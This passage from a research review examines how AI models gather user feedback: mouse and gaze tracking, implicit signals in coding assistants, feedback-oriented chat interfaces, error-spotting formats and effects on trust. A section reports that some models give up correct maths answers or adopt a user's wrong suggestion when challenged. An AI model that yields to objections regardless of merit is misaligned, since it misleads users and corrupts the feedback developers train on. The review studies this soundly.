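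After removing unreliable participants, the researchers had data from 59 workers. A reward model given only the text of the question and answers predicted the workers' choices 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. One that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Most of the useful information came from how long people spent on each answer and how far they read.

The 64% accuracy is probably an overestimate, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the cases they later used to test the model. With all the measurements, accuracy was 61%.

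Mouse movements were more informative than gaze, particularly for long answers, which people have to scroll through. The researchers used the predicted preferences to train eight small models with a version of DPO, then had GPT-4.1 mini score the models' answers from 1 to 10. Predictions based on mouse data raised the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions based on text alone. The workers' own stated preferences raised it by only 0.11. Chang and colleagues think the predictions worked better because each included a confidence level, which allowed clear cases to count more in training. If so, part of the 0.35-point gain came from the training method rather than from the information in the mouse data.

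Attention probably doesn't show whether a user is dissatisfied. The reward model treats time spent reading as a sign that someone likes an answer, which may often be true when people choose between two decent ones. But a person might also spend longer on a paragraph because it is confusing or looks wrong, and someone who sees that an answer is exactly right might read one line and leave.

The method did poorly when workers rated one answer at a time, which is how most users of a chat assistant see answers. Mouse and gaze data, together with text length, explained only about 5% of the variation in their ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers note that individual workers rarely changed their rating within a session, which left little to predict. Reading behaviour also can't reveal an error the reader hasn't noticed, and these workers knew little about their topics.

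Tracking attention raises more serious privacy concerns than reading complaints does. A user who moves the mouse away from a bad answer hasn't chosen to tell the assistant anything, unlike one who types "No, Thursday." The workers agreed to the recording, and the researchers stored no video and anonymized the workers, but a company might be less careful. Browsers ask for permission before a website can use the camera, but not before it tracks the mouse. Chang and colleagues warn that their work could encourage companies to track people without consent.

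Complaints still raise a privacy problem, because they often contain details about the user's work or life, and a model that learns from them may repeat those details. Personas like those used by Jin and colleagues raise a bigger one, because they combine many conversations into a profile of one person.

### What silence means in systems that train on use

Coding assistants have an advantage over chatbots because what a programmer does with the code is some evidence of its quality. Daily Dose of Data Science gives two examples of the rewards Cursor uses to train its Composer model: whether the user kept an edit, and whether they sent a dissatisfied follow-up. A developer who deletes Composer's code without comment therefore still gives Cursor feedback. Developers in SWE-chat deleted a lot of their agents' code by hand, so this kind of feedback could be plentiful.

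The signal is also crude, because people delete working code when they change their plans. Cursor describes the reward as noisy and says it needs large batches of data to make progress. Even with those batches, the improvements described earlier were small.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment that treats silence in the opposite way. RLinf, an open-source project, modified a coding assistant that suggests the next piece of code as the programmer types. Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion gives the model a positive signal. If the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, the system records a rejection. It therefore records a rejection when the programmer stops to answer the phone, and a positive signal even when the programmer deletes the accepted code a minute later.

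The systems differ in what they conclude when a user says nothing.

| System | What it looks for | What it assumes if the user says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer | Edits kept, dissatisfied follow-ups | Presumably approval, if the edit stays |
| RLinf's code completion | Tab pressed within ten seconds | Rejection |
| Meta's reward model for hearts | Heart reactions | No approval |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | The user's next message | Nothing, if the user leaves |

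The last method comes closest to ignoring silence. If the user leaves, there is no next message and the model learns nothing from that answer. If the user changes the subject, for example by asking for 27 × 4 after receiving an email draft, the signal is close to zero. But it is sometimes slightly positive, so a user who overlooks a mistake and moves on may still reinforce it a little.

Jin and colleagues have another way to use requests that received no reaction. Their model writes 64 answers to each request, a reward model uses the user's persona to pick the best and worst, and the first model trains on that pair. The trained model did very well on AlpacaEval 2, scoring 77.9%, but it scored 77.0% when the reward model ignored the personas. Nearly all of the improvement on that benchmark therefore came from the reward model's general scoring of answer quality, and very little from what users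 had revealed about themselves.

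## Which designs get users to object more, and what do they cost?

Letting people comment on a particular passage makes their feedback more specific, and laying out an assistant's reasoning well can help them catch more mistakes. Whether either leads to better answers is much less clear. In one experiment that tested this, people found a new design easier and more useful than ordinary text but corrected no more mistakes with it.

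### An interface built for feedback

After interviews about the four barriers to feedback, *Feedback by Design* tested FeedbackGPT, a chat interface meant to lower those barriers. The interface looks much like ChatGPT, runs on GPT-4o and adds seven features.

| Feature | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Inline comments | Highlight a passage in green or red and attach a comment |
| Undo and redo | Return to an earlier point without starting a new chat |
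| Feedback huddle | Open a side conversation in which the model asks what the user means |
| Quick actions | Send a saved instruction with one click |
| Feedback check | Get advice on making a message clearer before sending it |
| Explanation | Ask how the model interpreted the feedback |
| Split view | Compare two versions side by side |

Twenty people, recruited through technology companies and universities, each completed two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT. They spent at least 20 minutes on each task. The tasks, such as a fellowship application, drew on personal experience, so the model couldn't do them well without the user's help.

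The researchers counted a message as feedback if it came after the first answer and judged, corrected or guided the model's work.

| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the user's goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 78% | 85% |
| Average length of a feedback message, in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Perceived productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 |
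| Perceived quality of the output, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The differences in goals, specificity and length were statistically significant, and the other three were not. Two people restarted their conversation in ChatGPT, while nobody did in FeedbackGPT.

The increase in specific feedback is the most convincing result, because nearly every participant improved. One said they could comment on several places instead of copying out each passage and describing the problem. But some of the increase comes from the design itself. A comment attached to a sentence already marks where to make a change, so even a comment written with little effort is fairly specific.

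The increase in length is weaker evidence. The researchers used length to measure whether people kept giving feedback as the work went on, but someone can write one long message and then stop giving feedback. FeedbackGPT also adds the highlighted passages to the user's message, and the paper doesn't say whether the character count includes them. If it does, someone who highlights a 300-character sentence and types "too vague" counts as having written more than 300 characters of feedback.

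The paper also concludes that people gave feedback more often, but its results compare the content and length of messages, not the number of messages people sent. The results also don't show more pushback, because "keep the introduction but shorten the methods" counts as feedback even if the user was happy with the draft.

Nine of the 20 participants felt the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. One said that commenting took more mental effort but gave them more control. Typing all the extra text at 40 words a minute would add nearly two minutes to each message, and participants didn't think the result was noticeably better. Nobody independent rated the finished drafts, so they may have improved without the participants noticing.

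The experiment added seven features at once, so it can't show which of them helped. It also can't show whether people would keep using them after the first hour. Participants praised inline comments most, and a test of that feature alone, over several weeks of ordinary work, would show whether it helps and whether people keep using it.

### Helping users notice mistakes

Most of FeedbackGPT's features help only users who already know that something is wrong. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied the earlier step of spotting the mistake. They asked 125 people to each check ten AI-written solutions to school maths problems and identify the faulty step in any that were wrong. Participants saw the solutions in one of four formats.

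| Format | Errors detected | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text with coloured highlights, one step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Lines resembling a computer program | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Diagram linking each quantity to the next | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

People using the new formats were more accurate and faster, so better checking doesn't always take more effort. But finding errors was the participants' only task, and nine in ten of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error. Someone using an assistant at work expects most answers to be right and has other things to do.

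A similar idea worked less well in Schröppel (2026), *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Eighty people each checked four maths solutions, two of them wrong. If they thought a solution was wrong, they explained the mistake at the step where they saw it, and the model tried again from there. One group saw ordinary step-by-step text, while the other saw separate, self-contained steps with links showing which earlier steps each one relied on.

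| | Ordinary text | Self-contained steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| People who caught at least one mistake | 24 of 43 | 13 of 37 |
| Mistakes put right after feedback, among those people | 60% | 36% |

Users rated the new design significantly higher on ease and usefulness. They did worse at judging solutions and correcting mistakes with it, though those differences could be due to chance. At the least, people's opinion of a design is a poor guide to whether it helps them correct mistakes.

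Schröppel suggests that length was the problem, because the self-contained solutions were about three times as long. That fits Zhou and colleagues' results, since their formats rearranged the same reasoning without adding much to read. However, the studies also used different errors. Zhou and colleagues planted theirs, while Schröppel used mistakes a fairly capable model had made by itself, which may be harder to see.

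*U-Lens* (2026) presents an interface for long answers. It marks uncertain passages, ranks them by how much attention they deserve and helps the reader decide what to do about each. This could save people from checking everything. But they may treat unmarked passages as safe, and confident mistakes may be the ones that go unmarked.

Designers can also slow people down. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) tested a writing assistant that requires people to engage with the task before it unlocks the AI. Its users reported more effort than people using a standard chatbot (5.15 compared with 4.47), but the researchers detected no increase in frustration, time pressure or disruption to their writing. Users may therefore tolerate some extra work, but these results don't show whether they would catch more errors.

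### Helping users say what is wrong

If a user knows that an answer is bad but can't explain why, the assistant can ask. Reviewing earlier research, Lachenmaier and colleagues report that people prefer specific questions about their own request, while language models often ask generic ones. Models also ask more and more questions as a conversation goes on, whereas people usually stop trying to clear up a misunderstanding after one or two attempts. When the manager types "That's wrong" about her note, she can answer "Is it the day or the time?" in one word, while "Could you tell me more about what you'd like?" leaves her to do most of the explaining.

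*FeedAIde* (Ebrahimi Pourasad, Saghiri and Maalej, 2026) tested this approach on complaints about a phone app. When a user starts a report, the system takes a screenshot, checks the user's recent actions and suggests up to three possible problems. The user picks one or writes something else, then answers two short follow-up questions.

The researchers tested the new system with gym staff whose work app already had a plain text box for feedback. Participants used both methods to recreate four earlier reports, two about bugs and two requesting features. They found the new system easier and more helpful. Two industry experts assessed the 54 resulting reports and judged those from the new system better, especially in completeness.

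The gym's feedback had been scarce as well as vague, with about 20 active users submitting only two reports through the app in over a year. Because the researchers told participants what to report, the test can't show whether the new system would get users to submit more reports. Suggested complaints could also lead people to report a problem they don't have, particularly if choosing a suggestion is quicker than typing.

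A stop button lets users object before the assistant has finished, which limits the damage from a mistake. But a stop alone gives the assistant little information, because users of coding agents also press the button when the agent is slow or when they want to take over. A short question after the stop, such as "Wrong approach, or do you want to continue yourself?", could separate these cases. It should be easy to skip, since someone who has just stopped an agent that was going wrong may not want to answer.

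### Asking for a quick verdict

The assistant can also ask users for a rating whether or not they have complained. Deng and Murari (2021), in *When a voice assistant asks for feedback*, studied an Amazon voice assistant that followed some of its replies with a question such as "did that answer your question?" They used live tests and statistical analysis to study what affected customers' experience, and identified the question's timing and frequency as two of the main factors. They recommend using these factors to limit when the assistant asks.

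Often asking users whether an answer worked is especially wasteful when the assistant is usually right. Suppose 5% of its answers fail, half of the users who get a failed answer say so when asked, and 3% of the other users say "no" by mistake or because they are annoyed about something else. If the assistant asks 1,000 times, it gets 25 true reports of failure and about 29 false ones. That is 40 interruptions for each true report, and more than half of the reports are false.

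It would help to ask only after answers that seem risky. If 25% of those answers fail, 1,000 questions produce 125 true reports and about 23 false ones. But the assistant would never ask about failures it had no reason to suspect, so developers would still need to ask some users at random or check a random sample of silent conversations themselves.

A yes or no is easy to record but doesn't show what to fix. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) describes a chatbot that collected several kinds of feedback, from a simple verdict to multiple-choice answers and free text. If a user said the bot should have searched the internet for something else and supplied a better query, the bot had to use that query in its next turn. The researchers required this because a poor chatbot might otherwise get stuck, leaving the user no choice but to abandon the conversation.

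### Does correcting a system lower trust in it?

Companies might hesitate to ask users for corrections if asking made users think less of the product. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found some evidence that it does. They showed 153 people 90 images in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone judged whether the boxes in each image were right. One group also had to fix mistakes by deleting or drawing boxes, and the researchers told them that the program would learn from their corrections.

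The researchers had actually chosen all the boxes in advance, and the boxes were wrong in 18 of the 90 images. The people who fixed mistakes thought the program was less accurate and trusted it less, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the session. The effects were small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 5% in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues think fixing a mistake makes it more memorable.

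Both groups judged every image, so the experiment doesn't show that asking for an opinion lowers trust. It also changed two things at once: the work of fixing mistakes and users' belief that the program was learning.

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), the same researchers separated the effect of fixing mistakes from the effect of believing that the program was learning. Their first experiment had 107 participants and reused some of the 2020 data. The belief had no significant effect. People who fixed mistakes were more likely to think the program had got worse over time, but their trust was not significantly lower, and the difference in perceived accuracy fell just short of significance. The abstract says that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the detailed results are a better guide.

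In two further experiments, with 238 people in total, a program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Letting some participants change the list of words it treated as most relevant had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people react differently when feedback is partly a matter of opinion, because they feel they are shaping the system instead of correcting its mistakes. That may be right, but the text and image tasks also differed in other ways.

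Overall, the loss of trust seems small and inconsistent. It may not even be harmful, since someone who copies an assistant's answers into their work without reading them would be better off remembering its mistakes. The experiments required feedback, so people who can choose when to correct an assistant might react differently.

### How the assistant responds

Users have good reason to stop making corrections that get ignored, as some of the people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* did. Paying attention to users' feedback also seems to encourage more of it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) cite work by Buschmeier and Kopp on an artificial agent that paid attention to listeners' small signals, such as nods and brief remarks. This led people to give more feedback and rate the conversation as more helpful.

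But an assistant shouldn't accept every correction, because users are sometimes wrong. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested how five language models balance the risk of accepting wrong corrections against the risk of rejecting right ones. They gave each model 2,511 maths problems that had an answer and 2,600 that didn't, then challenged every response in three ways: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer included, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" (36 was never the right answer).

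The table shows what happened on the problems that had an answer. The ranges cover the three challenges.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | up to 62%, depending on the challenge |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely gave up a right answer but hardly ever corrected a wrong one. DeepSeek corrected most of its wrong answers and abandoned many of its right ones. The figures for wrong answers are less certain because they rest on fewer cases. Claude, for example, got only about 50 of these problems wrong. The paper's appendix also gives DeepSeek an overall accuracy of 37% after a challenge, which conflicts with the table. DeepSeek started with 95% of its answers right and kept more than half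 of them, so it should have scored above 50%.

Which behaviour is better depends on how often users are right to object. Let w be the share of objections that are justified, r the chance that the model corrects a wrong answer when challenged, and d the chance that it abandons a right one. Each objection then changes the expected number of right answers by

w·r − (1 − w)·d

When the objection is "Are you sure?", DeepSeek has an r of about 0.66 and a d of about 0.43, while GPT-4o has an r of roughly 0.075 and a d of roughly 0.007. These are the resulting changes per 100 objections.

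| Objections that are justified | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1 | −21 |
| 50% | +3 | +11 |
| 90% | +7 | +55 |

DeepSeek's tendency to change its answers when users object does more good than harm once about 40% of objections are justified. A design that encourages people to object to everything could push the share below that level and make the answers worse. Extra objections would do little harm with GPT-4o, but users would probably notice that they also achieve little.

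A model that gives in too easily also makes objections less informative. If it apologises and changes its answer whether or not the user is right, the user can't tell from the change who was mistaken. Developers reading the log can't tell either, and if they assume the revised answer is better, they will train the next model on errors that users introduced.

Detailed objections can mislead a model more than vague ones. When Claude had wrongly given a number for a problem with no answer, asking whether it was sure led it to recognise at least a third of the time that no answer existed. Suggesting 36 as the answer cut that to 13%, and Claude often gave another wrong answer instead. GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt the suggestion. An interface that encourages users to propose fixes therefore needs a model that checks them, because users who correctly spot a wrong answer may still propose a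 wrong one.

All five models are now well behind the best available, so their exact scores matter less than the trade-off. Maths problems also have clear right answers, whereas there is little reason for an assistant to dispute the manager's view that her note sounds stiff.

### Measuring true corrections

A better test of these designs would count the mistakes that get corrected because users object. Researchers could randomly assign each person an interface, show them some correct answers and some with planted errors, and record which errors they report and which correct answers they object to. The assistant would then respond to each objection, and the researchers would check whether its new answers were right.

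This invented example, with 100 faulty and 100 sound answers for each interface, shows why the length of feedback isn't enough.

| | Plain chat | Chat that prompts for comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an objection, in characters | 200 | 500 |
| Errors reported | 40 | 45 |
| Sound answers objected to | 5 | 25 |
| Errors corrected after a report | 30 | 34 |
| Sound answers spoiled after an objection | 1 | 8 |
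| Net gain in right answers | 29 | 26 |

The second interface produces longer objections and more reports of real errors, but it leaves users with fewer right answers.

The most useful single measure is the net gain in right answers per minute of the user's time, excluding errors that the assistant would have fixed if asked to check its work. The exclusion matters because the large model in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests fixed most planted errors without being shown a complaint, and adding one raised its success rate by only about nine percentage points.

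Schröppel's measure of errors corrected after feedback is close to what is needed, but it leaves out people who never noticed an error. A design could therefore make errors harder to notice without lowering its score. Counting every planted error, including those nobody mentioned, would avoid this.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' method of planting errors would work for such a test. Their model swapped names, reversed conditions, and switched cause and effect. In one example, it cut the words that limited a deletion command to inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account. The model also rated how hard each error was to spot, so researchers could see whether a design helps with subtle mistakes or only with obvious ones.

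The method suits technical and reasoning questions better than creative writing. When people checked a sample of the altered answers, they agreed that 92% of the answers to difficult technical and reasoning questions were now wrong, but only 59% of the answers to creative writing requests. If the problem with a poem or note is that it's dull or stiff, there may be no error to plant. To study such cases, researchers would have to ask users privately what they disliked, then check how much of it the users had told the assistant.
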